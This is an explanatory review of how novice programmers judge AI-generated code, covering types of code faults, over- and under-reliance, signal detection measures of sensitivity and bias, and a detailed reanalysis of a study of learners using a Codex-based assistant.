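# How students decide to edit, keep or delete AI-generated code, and what it implies for human oversight

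## AI code assistants in programming courses

An AI code assistant is a program that uses a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to write computer code from instructions in ordinary language. Most students who learn to program now use one. Each time it produces code, the student has to decide whether to keep it, edit it, delete it, or ask for something else. Beginners make this choice without the experience to tell good code from bad at a glance. Computing education researchers have been studying how they decide since the first assistants reached classrooms. The question also matters outside programming, where many people now have to judge AI output in fields they have not mastered.

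### What a first course asks for

Students in a first programming course learn a small set of constructs (variables, conditions, loops, functions, lists) and spend most of the course practicing them by writing many short programs. *Programming Is Hard* (Becker, Luxton-Reilly et al., 2022) describes the standard approach as dozens of small exercises with automatic checking. *Scaffolding Metacognition in Programming Education* (Ma, Li et al., 2025) studied one such course at a Japanese university. The course had 57 exercises and 14 lessons, each lesson split between lecture and hands-on work. The university's learning system logged and marked every submission.

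Automatic marking uses tests that run the student's code on a fixed input and compare the result with the expected one. Students can read some tests in advance. Others are hidden, and a student whose code fails one learns that it failed but not on what input.

Tests rarely cover everything a teacher cares about. *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (Rahe and Maalej, 2025) describes a first-semester course at the University of Hamburg in which human tutors review the major exercises in person. The code has to run, give the right results, meet the stated requirements, follow the course's style rules and stay within what the student could plausibly have learned. Tutors also reject work that students can't explain. By contrast, *Revisiting the Performance of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Introductory Object-Oriented Programming Assessments* (Lepp and Kaimre, 2026) describes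 a first-year Java course at the University of Tartu in which automated tests check only that the required parts are present, and students must work out for themselves whether the logic is sound.

### Three forms of assistant

A prompt is a request to an assistant in ordinary language, and a re-prompt is a further request made after seeing the answer. For a beginner's exercise, students can paste in the full exercise text as the prompt.

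Line completion, which came first, works inside the editor, the program in which people type code. As the student types, the tool suggests the rest of the line, or a whole function, in place, and the student accepts the suggestion with a keystroke or keeps typing to ignore it. The prompt is whatever is already in the file, including comments, which are notes in ordinary language that have no effect when the program runs. The best-known tool of this kind, GitHub Copilot, was released as a preview in June 2021, and GitHub (2022) made it free to verified students a year later.

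Chat assistants arrived with ChatGPT in November 2022. Students type a question in a separate window and get back code, usually with an explanation. The code enters their own program only when they copy it there, as *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) notes in its history of these tools.

A coding agent goes further by editing the files and running the programs itself, over many steps. Such tools existed in 2023, but their models were not capable enough. According to the same history, the best score at the time on SWE-bench, a collection of real repair tasks from software projects, was 1.96%. The agents that changed daily practice came in 2025, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex (which shares its name with a 2021 OpenAI model discussed below). *Agentic Education* (2026) describes them as moving the developer's role "from driver to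 reviewer".

Students quickly got free access to agents. The AI code editor Cursor gave verified students a free year from about May 2025, according to AlternativeTo's *Cursor makes its Pro AI coding plan free for a year*. By 2026, GitHub's free student plan included unlimited completions and limited chat and agent use. Students' habits have changed more slowly. *Is This Code Mine?* (Pinto, Freitas and Ribeiro, 2026) surveyed 33 students close to graduation at a Brazilian university in autumn 2026. Before their course required agents, 70% used AI for programming at least daily, but only 21% had ever let an agent work on its own.

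### One exercise, from prompt to test

Take a typical early exercise: write a function that receives a list of numbers and returns how many of them are negative. (A function is a named piece of code that takes an input and gives back a result.) The student pastes that sentence into a chat assistant, and suppose this Python code comes back:

```python
def count_negatives(numbers):
    count = 0
    for n in numbers:
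        if n <= 0:
            count = count + 1
    return count
```

The code sets a counter to zero and goes through the list one number at a time, adding one whenever the condition on the fourth line holds. It then returns the total. The condition uses `<=`, which means "less than or equal to", so the function counts zeros as negative numbers. It should use `<`.

The student can first act before running the code. A student who reads the fourth line closely can correct the program by deleting one character. One who doesn't trust the code, or can't follow it, can delete all of it and start over, or re-prompt with "zero is not negative". The student can also keep the code as it is. This stage may last only a second with line completion, but with chat it lasts as long as it takes to copy the answer across.

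The student then tests the function on the list 4, −2, −9, and it returns 2, as expected. A student who stops here keeps wrong code with what looks like good evidence for it. A second test, on 4, 0, −2, −9, should also return 2, but the function returns 3. The student can now reconsider all the options with better information. Editing means finding the one bad character. Deleting throws away five good lines with the bad one. A re-prompt may bring back the same function with the error corrected, or a quite different function that the student has to read from scratch. If the failing test is hidden, the student has to choose without knowing that zero is the problem.

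Passing every test does not close the matter either, since the student can still rewrite code that works, for better or worse.

An agent would do most of this itself. It would write the function, run the tests, feed any failure back into the model and produce a corrected line, perhaps before the student had looked at anything. The student's main decision would then be what to do with the finished result. If none of the tests included a zero, that result would still contain the fault.

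### How generated code goes wrong

Some code will not run at all. If the colon is missing from the fourth line above, for example, Python stops with an error message. Lepp and Kaimre found that chatbots still produce code that fails in this way. They pasted six complete Java programming tests from the Tartu course into five chatbots and graded the first answer each time, for a total of 30 programs. Two would not compile, meaning that Java could not turn them into something runnable. One contained three single quotation marks in a row, and the other lacked an import, a line that tells Java where to find ready-made code. Both scored zero under the course's rules, although adding the import would have earned the second program full marks. This is the easiest kind of fault for a student to notice, because it produces an error message.

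Code that runs but gives wrong results produces no such message. The `<=` function is one example. It is also near-miss code, which is correct except for one small, local fault. The fault is hard to catch by reading because the code looks almost exactly like the right answer.

A generated program can also do something nobody asked for. If the assistant had sorted the list before counting, the count would be right and the tests would pass, but any other part of the program that relied on the original order would misbehave. The departures from the task in Lepp and Kaimre's sample were milder. All five chatbots wrote full sets of methods (functions that belong to an object) for reading and changing every variable, although the task asked for these only if necessary. One DeepSeek program made it possible to save a class to disk, which the task never mentioned. ChatGPT's programs also missed a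 requirement by leaving methods open to the rest of the program where the task called for private ones. The Tartu researchers had recorded the same mistake a year earlier.

The last kind of trouble is code that is correct but unsuitable. An assistant could solve the counting exercise in a single line:

```python
return sum(n < 0 for n in numbers)
```

This works because Python treats "true" as 1 when it adds. A student in the third week of a course is unlikely to know that and would struggle to explain the line to a tutor. Lepp and Kaimre saw the same thing at a larger scale, with chatbots using sorting and averaging techniques from outside the course's core material. They did not count these as errors. Under the Hamburg rules, a tutor would treat such an answer as probable plagiarism unless the student showed a strong grasp of it. Correctness is therefore separate from fitness, which is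 whether code suits the task, the project and the person. Mahmoud (2026) makes the same distinction for larger projects in *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education*, where code can be correct in isolation and still be insecure or a poor match for the system around it.

### How often the assistants are right

Early results were mixed. Becker and colleagues report that Codex, the 2021 OpenAI model that powered GitHub Copilot, solved 29% of the problems in OpenAI's own test set on the first try and 70% with repeated attempts. That test set did not consist of course exercises, but Codex also outscored almost 80% of the students on exam questions from an introductory course. Models then improved quickly. Ma and colleagues cite a comparison on 599 exercises from three Python courses, in which GPT-3 failed most of the assessments and GPT-4 passed whole courses without human help.

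By 2026 the strongest models had no room left to improve on problems of this type. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) tested models on 80 problems, graded from easy to extra-hard, and the top models solved all of them in Python.

Lepp and Kaimre's results are closer to what a student would encounter, since they mostly used the free versions of the chatbots and real course material in Estonian. Apart from the two programs that would not compile, every program scored between 15 and 16 points out of 16, while the students averaged 14.61 on the first test and 13.39 on the second. Still, only 18 of the 30 programs earned full marks. Thirty programs are too few to establish an error rate, but the code these chatbots gave a first-year student in 2026 seems to have been nearly always close to correct and quite often imperfect. The chatbots also did worse on short questions about concepts than on writing whole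 programs. For example, all five wrongly answered that a Java interface (a list of methods that a class must provide) cannot contain constants. Such errors are a problem for a student who doubts a piece of code and asks the same chatbot to explain it.

Most of the research on students' decisions used models much weaker than those of late 2026, including Codex, Meta's Code Llama (2023), and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini (2024) and GPT-4.1 (2025). Studies take so long to run and publish that the model is usually out of date by the time the results appear. For example, the students in Rahe and Maalej's paper, published in July 2025, used GPT-3.5. The assistant error rates in these studies are therefore a poor guide to how often students will encounter wrong code today. The findings about how students respond to wrong code may well stay accurate for longer, though that needs checking.

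### Who uses them, and for what

In recent surveys, between three quarters and nearly all programming students reported using AI. Lepp (2026), in *Understanding Generative AI Use in Programming MOOCs*, surveyed participants in two open online Python courses for people with little or no experience, run in 2025/26. In the shorter course, 75.9% of 187 respondents had used AI, and in the longer one, 82.4% of 182. Respondents were adults, with an average age of about 37. In the Tartu Java course, the figure was 87.8% of those who answered. Stephenson and Armstrong (2026), in *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*, found that 95% of 1,054 British undergraduates across all subjects used AI in some way, and about 17% used it to write code.

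Students mostly say they want help rather than finished answers. Among the AI users in Lepp's two courses, 76.1% and 88.7% used it for debugging, while only 11.3% and 12.0% had asked for code solutions. *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (2026) reports that almost all students in its first course, which permitted AI, used it on each assignment, but only 27 of 92 said it had written code for them.

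These numbers deserve some suspicion because they are self-reports about something many teachers frown on. When Rahe and Maalej logged what students typed, 23 of 37 chose to use the chatbot, and most of those 23 eventually asked it for a complete solution. A request for debugging also often returns a corrected version of the code, so a student who never asks for a solution can still have AI-written lines to accept or refuse.

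### Why this counts as oversight

Oversight here means judging AI output and using that judgement to accept, change or reject it, or to redirect the AI. A student who receives generated code does this by keeping, editing or deleting the code, or by re-prompting the assistant. The student is also responsible for the outcome, since whoever submits the program receives the grade.

Fisler, Krishnamurthi and Littman (2026), in *Teaching Novice Computing and Programming in the Agentic AI Era*, compare a coding agent to a "flaky compiler". A compiler translates a programming language into instructions a machine can run, and programmers normally trust its output without looking at it. An agent translates ordinary language into a program, but the translation is sometimes wrong, so somebody has to check it. Fisler and colleagues want introductory courses to teach students to take responsibility for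 work they produce with AI.

Beginners are poorly equipped to oversee AI-generated code. Mahmoud points out that the less a learner knows, the more persuasive fluent output can be. Even among the near-graduates in Pinto and colleagues' survey, only 36% believed they could assess whether generated code is correct, though 61% believed they could write instructions that get an agent to the result they want. Students who can't reliably assess code may keep bad code (over-reliance) or delete good code (under-reliance). Programming exercises are convenient for studying both errors because the researcher usually knows the right answer and can check the student's decision against it.

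## What counts as a right or wrong decision about generated code

To score a student's decision, a researcher needs to know whether the code was right as generated and what the student did with it. Code counts as right here, regardless of its fitness, if it does what the exercise asks on every input the exercise allows, including inputs that no test covers.

| Code as it arrived | Keep | Delete | Edit |
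|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Correct keep | Needless deletion | Harmless edit if the code still works, breaking edit if it no longer does |
| Wrong | Missed fault | Correct deletion | Repair if the code now works, failed repair if it does not |

Keeping or deleting code settles the outcome at once. After an edit, the researcher has to check the code a second time.

A breaking edit makes the assistant's correct code wrong. For example, the assistant might write the function that counts negative numbers, this time with the correct condition, `n < 0`. A student who thinks the last line looks out of place might then indent `return count` to line up with the `if`. That puts the line inside the loop, so the function stops after the first number. On the list 4, −2, −9, it returns 0 instead of 2.

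Students can fail to repair code for different reasons. One may notice that the function mistakenly counts zeros but change the wrong line. Another may miss the fault and only rename a variable, which a log of the session would still show as an edit.

A re-prompt produces a new piece of code and therefore a new decision. If the new code replaces the old code, the old code counts as deleted.

### Reliance, trust and automation bias

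In the table, a missed fault is over-reliance and a needless deletion is under-reliance. Both terms also apply to AI output other than code, such as when a student follows wrong advice or refuses useful advice. Appropriate reliance means keeping what is right and rejecting or repairing what is wrong, so it includes correct keeps, correct deletions and repairs. A breaking edit doesn't fit any of these terms well, because the student introduced the error rather than following wrong output or discarding right output. A study that sorts every mistake into over-reliance or under-reliance therefore has no suitable category for it.

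Researchers usually report the two errors as separate rates, and the same student can score high on both. In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025) measured over-reliance as the percentage of misleading recommendations that a student followed, and under-reliance as the percentage of helpful ones that the student rejected.

Trusting an AI is different from relying on it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on how people use AI advice, treats trust as an attitude, which researchers mostly measure by asking people, and reliance as behavior, which researchers can observe. People's trust and reliance often don't match. A student who thinks poorly of a chatbot may still paste in its answer a few minutes before the deadline, and one who trusts it completely may delete its code because the course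 forbids AI. Among the students Pitts and colleagues studied, those who trusted the chatbot more after the task also tended to over-rely on it more, but the link was only moderate (a correlation of 0.44, where 1 would be perfect).

Automation bias is the tendency to favor a machine's answer over other evidence, including one's own reading. It is one possible cause of over-reliance, but a missed fault does not prove it. A student who reads `n <= 0` carefully but forgets about zero has no contrary evidence to override. To show automation bias, a researcher needs some sign that the student set aside a reason to doubt the code.

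*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that a person who agrees with an AI may have reached the same answer independently, so agreement doesn't always show reliance. Most experiments therefore ask for the person's own answer before showing the AI's, as 20 of the 22 in Raees and Papangelis's review did. But researchers disagree about how to score what happens next. Suppose a person starts with a wrong answer, gets wrong advice and ends up wrong. The traditional scheme scores this as over-reliance. A scheme from 2023 leaves it out, since it scores only cases where the advice and the first answer differ in correctness. A third scheme labels it "detrimental reliance". Students who ask for code usually have no first answer of their own, so the traditional scheme, which needs only the AI's output and the final decision, suits them best.

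### Separating skill from caution

Suppose two students each receive the same 14 suggestions, 8 sound and 6 flawed (the split Pitts and colleagues used), and can only keep or reject each one. Student A rejects 2 of the flawed suggestions and 1 of the sound ones. Student B rejects 4 of the flawed and 4 of the sound. Their scores are close, with 9 correct decisions for A and 8 for B, but they tend to make different errors. Four of A's five errors are keeping flawed code, while four of B's six are rejecting sound code.

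Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to perception, can describe this difference. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed applying it to people who have to catch inaccurate or unfair AI output in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*.

The idea is that each piece of code arouses some suspicion in the student. Flawed code arouses more on average, but the levels for flawed and sound code overlap a lot. For example, the near-miss function with `<=` looks fine to most readers, while the correct one-line version, `sum(n < 0 for n in numbers)`, looks strange to a beginner. The student rejects any code that arouses more suspicion than their personal threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the average suspicion aroused by flawed code and by sound code, and bias is the position of the threshold.

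The calculation starts from two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of flawed pieces that the student rejects. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sound pieces that the student rejects. The theory assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve, so a function called z can convert each rate into a distance along that curve, in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread). A rate of 0.5 becomes 0, a rate of 0.84 becomes about 1, and a rate of 0.16 becomes about −1. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give these formulas for sensitivity, written d′, and bias, written c:

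d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

z(H) is how far the average flawed piece lies above the student's threshold, and z(F) is the same distance for the average sound piece. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) cancels the threshold and leaves the gap between the two averages. Averaging z(H) and z(F) gives the distance from the threshold to the midpoint between flawed and sound code. The minus sign makes c positive when the threshold is high, meaning the student leans towards keeping code.

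| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, H | 2/6 = 0.33 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| False-alarm rate, F | 1/8 = 0.125 | 4/8 = 0.50 |
| z(H) | −0.43 | 0.43 |
| z(F) | −1.15 | 0 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| Bias, c | 0.79 | −0.22 |

A sensitivity of 0 would mean that a student cannot tell flawed code from sound code. By Stanislaw and Todorov's conversion, if A saw one flawed and one sound piece side by side, A would pick out the flawed one about 69% of the time, and B would do so about 62% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so neither student is good at this. The students differ more in bias, with A leaning clearly towards keeping code and B slightly towards rejecting it.

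The percentage of right decisions depends on both sensitivity and readiness to say "yes". Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the example of two people who score 84% and 74% on a memory test. Both have a sensitivity of 2.0, and their scores differ only because the second person is more ready to say "yes".

If a teacher told A to be more careful, A's threshold would fall, and A would catch more faults but also delete more good code. A can reduce both errors at once only by getting better at telling good code from faulty code.

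People seem to find that hard in other fields too. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analyzed ten datasets in which people judged things such as skin lesions, deepfake videos and hotel reviews with help from an AI. When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. Using the formula above, those rates give a sensitivity of about 0.43, the same as student B's. These people also leaned towards rejecting advice. (Berger and colleagues count accepting good advice as a hit, so their values for bias have the opposite sign.) But they had views of their own to defend, which a student who asks for code often doesn't.

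Fourteen decisions are too few to rank A and B on sensitivity. If A had caught one flawed piece instead of two, A's sensitivity would have been 0.18 instead of 0.72. The formulas also fail when a rate is 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. A common fix is to add 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the counts of flawed and sound pieces. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that d′ is a pure measure of sensitivity only if suspicion varies equally for flawed and sound items, and that yes-or-no decisions can't show whether it does. Equal variation seems doubtful for code, since flawed programs range from ones that won't run to nearly correct ones whose flaws almost everyone misses.

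A study also needs both correct and flawed code. If every piece is flawed, a student who reads well and a student who rejects everything will get the same perfect score.

### When most of the code is right

Six flawed pieces in 14 is convenient for an experiment, but the strongest assistants of 2026 make far fewer outright errors on beginners' exercises. If only 5 pieces in 100 were flawed and A's two rates stayed the same, A would reject about 12 of the 95 sound pieces (one in eight) and keep about 3 of the 5 flawed ones (two in three).

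A still misses faults and deletes good code at the same rates, but A's most common error has changed. With the original 14 suggestions, A missed four faults for every needless deletion. Now A makes more than three needless deletions for every missed fault. At A's rates, the two errors are equally common when about 16% of the code is wrong. A better assistant produces fewer faults to miss and more good code to delete by mistake, so a finding that students mostly over-rely, or mostly under-rely, holds only for the mix of right and wrong code in that study. The two rates are a better basis for comparing studies than the raw counts.

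Counting errors also leads to the odd conclusion that A would do better not to look at the code. A student who kept all 100 pieces without reading them would make 5 errors, while A makes about 15.

Some errors are usually worse than others, but the count treats them all as equally bad. A beginner who deletes a correct six-line function may lose a few minutes. One who keeps a faulty function may lose marks on a hidden test, and the fault may do far more harm in a program that other people use. If a missed fault does more than four times as much harm as a needless deletion, A's 3 missed faults do more harm in total than the 12 deletions.

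There is a formula for the best threshold. According to *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), it depends on how common the signals are, on the person's sensitivity, and on the costs and benefits of each outcome. *Atomoxetine modulates the relationship between perceptual abilities and response bias*, a study of monkeys doing a detection task, sets it out in full. With flawed code as the signal, p as the share of code that is wrong, and ln as the natural logarithm, it becomes:

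best c = ln[ (1 − p)/p × (cost of a needless deletion / cost of a missed fault) ] / d′

If 5% of the code is wrong and both errors are equally serious, the expression in square brackets equals 19. A's best threshold is then about 4.1 standard deviations above the neutral point, which in practice means keeping everything, so A is much too suspicious. If a missed fault is eleven times as serious as a needless deletion, the best threshold drops to about 0.8, almost exactly A's current threshold. How serious each error is depends on what the code is for.

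But A's rates probably would not stay the same. People tend to miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* describes the early explanation, that people become readier to answer "absent", and adds the hypothesis that their attention drifts. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found the same pattern among people labeling images, who missed fewer targets and raised more false alarms as targets became more common. In one of its studies, 10% of the images were targets, and individual labelers missed more than half of those. In cancer screening and airport baggage checks, targets can make up well under 1% of cases. The problem is serious enough there that Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) carried out a meta-analysis of these shifts in how readily people answer "absent",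 *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*.

None of that research involved code. If its findings also apply to code, a student with a better assistant would delete fewer than 12 good pieces and keep more than 3 of the 5 bad ones. The total number of errors would fall, but the student would catch a smaller share of the faults that remain.

### Cases that strain the definitions

The table is based on the assumption that what students do with code shows what they think of it. This fails when a student deletes code they know is correct because they want to practice writing it themselves. A simple count would record that as a needless deletion. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) offers a more lenient scheme, which compares the AI's advice with the answer the person would have reached alone and allows for benign outcomes. By that standard, the deletion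 has only taken extra time if the student's own version works just as well, but the student is worse off for refusing the help if their version is wrong.

A few such deletions can badly distort the results. Suppose student B thought two of the four sound pieces they deleted were correct, and rewrote them for practice. Scoring B's judgement instead of B's action raises sensitivity from 0.43 to about 1.1, well above A's. Bias moves from −0.22 to 0.12, so B no longer leans towards rejecting code. Researchers can avoid this by asking students whether they think the code is right before recording what they do with it.

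A student may also keep code that passes every test but that they can't explain. If the code is right, this counts as a correct keep, and the decision may be reasonable because good tests are evidence of correctness. But it doesn't show that the student can read code, and the Hamburg tutors would reject the work. A single correct keep also can't distinguish a student who relied on good tests from one who would have kept anything. Telling them apart requires a series of decisions that includes some flawed code, preferably with faults that the visible tests don't catch.

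When a student keeps wrong code as a draft and repairs it later, the score depends on when the researcher looks, because a log of accepted suggestions shows over-reliance even if the final submission shows a repair. In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, a study of 17 programmers, most of them students, Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023) sensibly scored over-reliance only when someone submitted a wrong solution without recognizing the error. They counted participants who had correctly identified the fault but ran out of time to fix it as having judged the code successfully. Their use of "under-reliance" is harder to accept, because they applied it to anyone who ran out of time while still checking the suggestions, and checking slowly is different from refusing useful code.

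The most awkward case is code whose tests are themselves wrong. Suppose a teacher writes a test for the counting function and mistakenly expects the list 4, 0, −2, −9 to give 3. The correct function, with `<`, now fails, and the faulty one, with `<=`, passes. A student who changes `<` to `<=` to satisfy the test has made a breaking edit, but the count records a repair. A student who sticks with the correct code gets a mark for over-reliance. Both have been scored backwards, and the one who understood the exercise better looks worse. (A student who cares mainly about the grade might still be wise to satisfy the test.)

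Incomplete tests are a more ordinary problem, and they make the count of over-reliance too low and the count of under-reliance too high. If no test includes a zero, the faulty function counts as right. Keeping it then counts as a correct decision, and spotting the fault and deleting the function counts as a needless deletion.

A test that exposes a fault helps only if someone checks the result carefully. One task in Ferdowsi and colleagues' study was to find the most common pair of letters in a string, breaking ties alphabetically. Two participants ran an almost correct suggestion on the provided input, which contained a tie, and did not notice that the code broke the tie wrongly. One of them had relied on a comment in the code that described the order as alphabetical.

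Outside the classroom, there may be no known correct answer to check the code against. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analyzed 527 accounts in which researchers described a time they had used AI for programming. The researchers mentioned running the code in 52.8% of the accounts and automated tests in only 3%. Their confidence in their evaluation was not reliably related to the checks they reported. Scientific programmers often write code because they don't know what the correct result should look like. An observer could record whether they kept, deleted or edited such code, but often couldn't tell which row of the table it belonged in.

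## What beginners did with 1,666 pieces of generated code

*How Novices Use LLM-Based Code Generators to Solve CS1 Coding Tasks* (Kazemitabaar, Hou and colleagues, 2023) studied 33 learners aged 10 to 17 who were writing Python for the first time. All but one had used a block-based language such as Scratch, in which children snap ready-made blocks together instead of typing. The study used 45 exercises with known answers and gave the learners an AI assistant built on Codex. The system logged every edit, run, request and submission.

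The researchers treated each request to the assistant as one case, for a total of 1,666 cases from 1,023 tasks. Learners completed another 356 tasks without the assistant. Two researchers sorted the cases by hand, noting what the learner had asked for, whether the code was sound and what the learner did with it. They agreed 87% of the time on a shared sample, then divided the rest between them.

### The experiment behind the logs

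The 33 learners were one group in a larger experiment, which took place in August 2022 according to *Learning to code with and without AI* (Henley and Kazemitabaar, 2024). In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners*, Kazemitabaar, Chow and colleagues (2023) gave 90 learners an hour's introduction to Scratch and a test. They paired learners with similar scores and randomly gave one of each pair the assistant. The study was finished by 33 learners with the assistant and 36 without it.

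In each of the 45 tasks, learners first wrote a program and then modified it. In one task, they wrote a program that rolled a die 1,000 times and counted the sixes, and then changed it to count all six faces. They could use the assistant only for the first part. Instructors marked submissions as they came in and sent wrong ones back with comments. Learners who had spent long enough on a task could skip it and see a correct solution, which they then had to modify.

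Learners with the assistant scored 80% on code-writing tasks, and those without it scored 44%. Everyone then changed code without help, and the assistant group scored 66% against 58%, a difference that could easily be chance. The groups did about equally well on a test the day after training. A week later the assistant group was ahead by 59% to 50% on writing code and 48% to 35% on changing it, but neither gap was statistically significant.

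The assistant's benefit was clearest among learners who had done well on the Scratch test. A week after training, those who had used it scored 86% on writing code, against 63% for similar learners who had not. Among learners with low Scratch scores, the averages were 34% with the assistant and 36% without it. Each of these subgroups had only 16 to 18 learners, so the result needs repeating. By contrast, in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students with AI help retained less than those without it, both immediately and 48 hours later.

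### What the assistant produced

Learners typed a request into a box beside the editor, and the code appeared at the cursor. The system sent Codex the request along with six short examples and whatever code was already in the editor. Learners could therefore ask for the next step without explaining the whole program, but Codex could also copy mistakes from their existing code.

When the researchers pasted in the 45 task descriptions, Codex immediately solved 41. Of the 1,666 pieces of code it generated for learners, 1,357 (81%) had no problem the researchers could identify. The most common faults in the rest were ignoring the task's requirements (87 pieces) and repeating code already in the editor (86). Another 60 lacked something small, usually the import of Python's random-number tools or the conversion of typed input into a number.

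Some of these faults came from the request. Learners got good code 81% of the time when they copied the task description, 72% when they reworded it but kept all the details, and 46% when they left details out. One learner who had not yet reached loops typed "user must enter a value" and received a loop that repeated until the value was valid, probably because of the word "must". In 22 cases, the code used something the learner had not been taught yet.

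### Keeping and deleting

The researchers recorded what had happened to 572 pieces of code by the time the learner made the next request. Learners had kept 304 unchanged (53%), deleted 206 (36%), made small changes to 41 (7%) and broken 21 (4%).

These 572 pieces leave out the last piece on every task, because no request followed it. Many of those last pieces must have been successes. On 400 tasks, for example, learners pasted in the description and submitted the result without writing any code themselves. Learners who asked again were more likely to have been unhappy with the first answer, so learners probably deleted less than 36% of the code overall.

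The researchers also don't say how many of the deleted or unchanged pieces were correct, so the 304 unchanged pieces could include missed faults and the 206 deleted pieces could include good code. One clue about the deletions comes from the 83 requests that learners made after clearing the whole editor. In 71 of these cases, they had been stuck with code that didn't work. In the other 12, or about one in seven of the 83, the code was correct but they had failed to test it properly, so they didn't need to start again.

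A smaller set of 72 pieces is easier to interpret because all of them contained incorrect code that should have been deleted. Learners deleted it in 45 cases, a hit rate of 0.63, and kept it in 27 (38%). There is no matching false-alarm rate for comparison.

Two of the 27 cases are extreme examples. One learner received only comments from Codex, ran them, saw no output and submitted them anyway. Another learner (P14) had written six lines with a logical error they couldn't fix. P14 pasted in the whole task description, and Codex repeated the faulty code from the editor. P14 then replaced their program with this copy and submitted it without running it.

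P14's decision counts as a missed fault, although it left the program no worse than before. It may not have been careless, since P14 was already stuck and submitting wrong code brought comments from an instructor. The logs don't show whether P14 recognized the code.

### Code that nobody asked for

In 204 cases, Codex added something the learner had not requested. Some of these additions were useful. When one learner's editor contained two numbers and a variable called `operator`, the request "check operator symbol" produced all four branches of a calculator. Another learner asked Codex to "check if a number is divisible", and it added "by 3", which is useful only if the task involves 3.

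Kazemitabaar and colleagues' preprint reports 166 decisions about this extra code. Learners handled it correctly in 103 cases, mistakenly left wrong code in place in 50 and removed useful code in 12, which adds up to 165 rather than 166. The preprint does not split the 103 correct decisions into wrong code removed and useful code kept, so the two error rates are unknown, and we can't tell whether learners were worse at rejecting wrong code than at keeping useful code.

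The counts limit how often learners could have kept wrong code or removed useful code. The researchers did not do the following calculation. Suppose *k* of the 103 correct decisions were about wrong code. Learners then kept 50 of 50 + *k* wrong pieces and removed 12 of 115 − *k* useful ones. If *k* is 0, they kept every wrong piece and removed only 10% of the useful ones. If *k* is 103, they kept 33% of the wrong pieces and removed every useful one. The counts allow both extremes, though both are unlikely.

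The published version of *How Novices Use LLM-Based Code Generators to Solve CS1 Coding Tasks* gives the same three counts out of 204 cases instead of 166, which leaves 39 decisions undescribed. Both versions also sort the extra code by quality: 70 pieces had to be deleted, 60 were ready to use and 54 were usable after changes. The other 20 have no label. Allowing the unlabeled pieces and undescribed decisions to fall either way gives these limits:

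| Extra code counted as wrong | Share of wrong code kept | Share of useful code removed |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown (165 decisions, no split) | 33% to 100% | 10% to 100% |
| The 70 pieces that had to be deleted | 56% to 100% | 9% to 45% |
| Those 70 and the 54 that needed changes | 35% to 72% | 15% to 85% |

If only the 70 pieces count as wrong, learners were clearly worse at removing wrong code than at keeping useful code. If code that needed changes also counts as wrong, the ranges overlap and either error could have been more common. The wider definition may be closer to what the researchers meant. Learners kept only 27 of the 72 pieces that should have been erased, and those 72 could be largely the same as the 70. In that case, many of the 50 mistakes would have to involve code that needed changes.

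### Editing and breaking

Learners correctly modified generated code 175 times. They also broke correct code 57 times and didn't fix it, about one break for every three successful edits. Those 57 cases were only 4% of the correct code that Codex produced, but most of that code needed no editing.

Many of the edits changed the wording of the output. One task was to multiply two numbers and put the result in a message. Codex produced `message = num1 * num2`, which stores only the number. Ten learners corrected this to `message = "num1 times num2 is " + str(num1 * num2)`, where `str` turns the number into text so that Python can join it to the rest of the message.

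A learner called P15 tried a similar edit. Codex had written a correct line that displays the length of a list:

```python
print(len(my_list))
```

P15 wanted the word "Length:" in front of the number and wrote this:

```python
print(len("Length:" + my_list))
```

The label is now inside the parentheses of `len`, so Python tries to join it to the list before measuring the list's length, and stops with an error. Putting the label outside would have worked, as in `print("Length:", len(my_list))`. P15 knew what the output should look like but didn't understand the line well enough to see where the label belonged. Other edits broke the code by accident, such as a deleted parenthesis that left the learner confused for the rest of the task.

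P15 also had trouble on a task that asked for the message "num is:" followed by a number. Their line lacked the `str` conversion, and when they described the message they wanted, Codex repeated the faulty line. Another learner, P6, was struggling to join text and a number in the same kind of message. P6 made a similar request and received a correct version, but compared it with their own line and fixed their line by hand instead of pasting in the generated code. Learners used generated code as an example in this way 26 times. Someone simply counting deletions could record P6's decision as a needless one.

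Some code failed because of where learners put it. They placed 69 pieces in the wrong position, for instance above the line that created a variable the code needed. In 18 cases, they kept both their old code and its replacement. The researchers acknowledge that this problem comes partly from the tool, which inserts code at the cursor.

When learners asked Codex again, they usually repeated the request word for word (109 times) or reworded it slightly (55 times). They added meaningful detail only 13 times. In six cases, they asked Codex to change a small value that they could have changed themselves.

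### Running the code

Learners ran 1,005 of the 1,666 pieces (60%). Of these, 720 worked and 285 produced errors or wrong behavior. The researchers count 485 pieces that learners did not run. Learners deleted 65 of those, moved on to the next request after 166, and submitted 63 as their final answer.

Learners submitted code without running it 63 times, on only about 6% of the tasks where they used Codex. An instructor was about to check the work, so skipping a run mattered less than it would in an exam.

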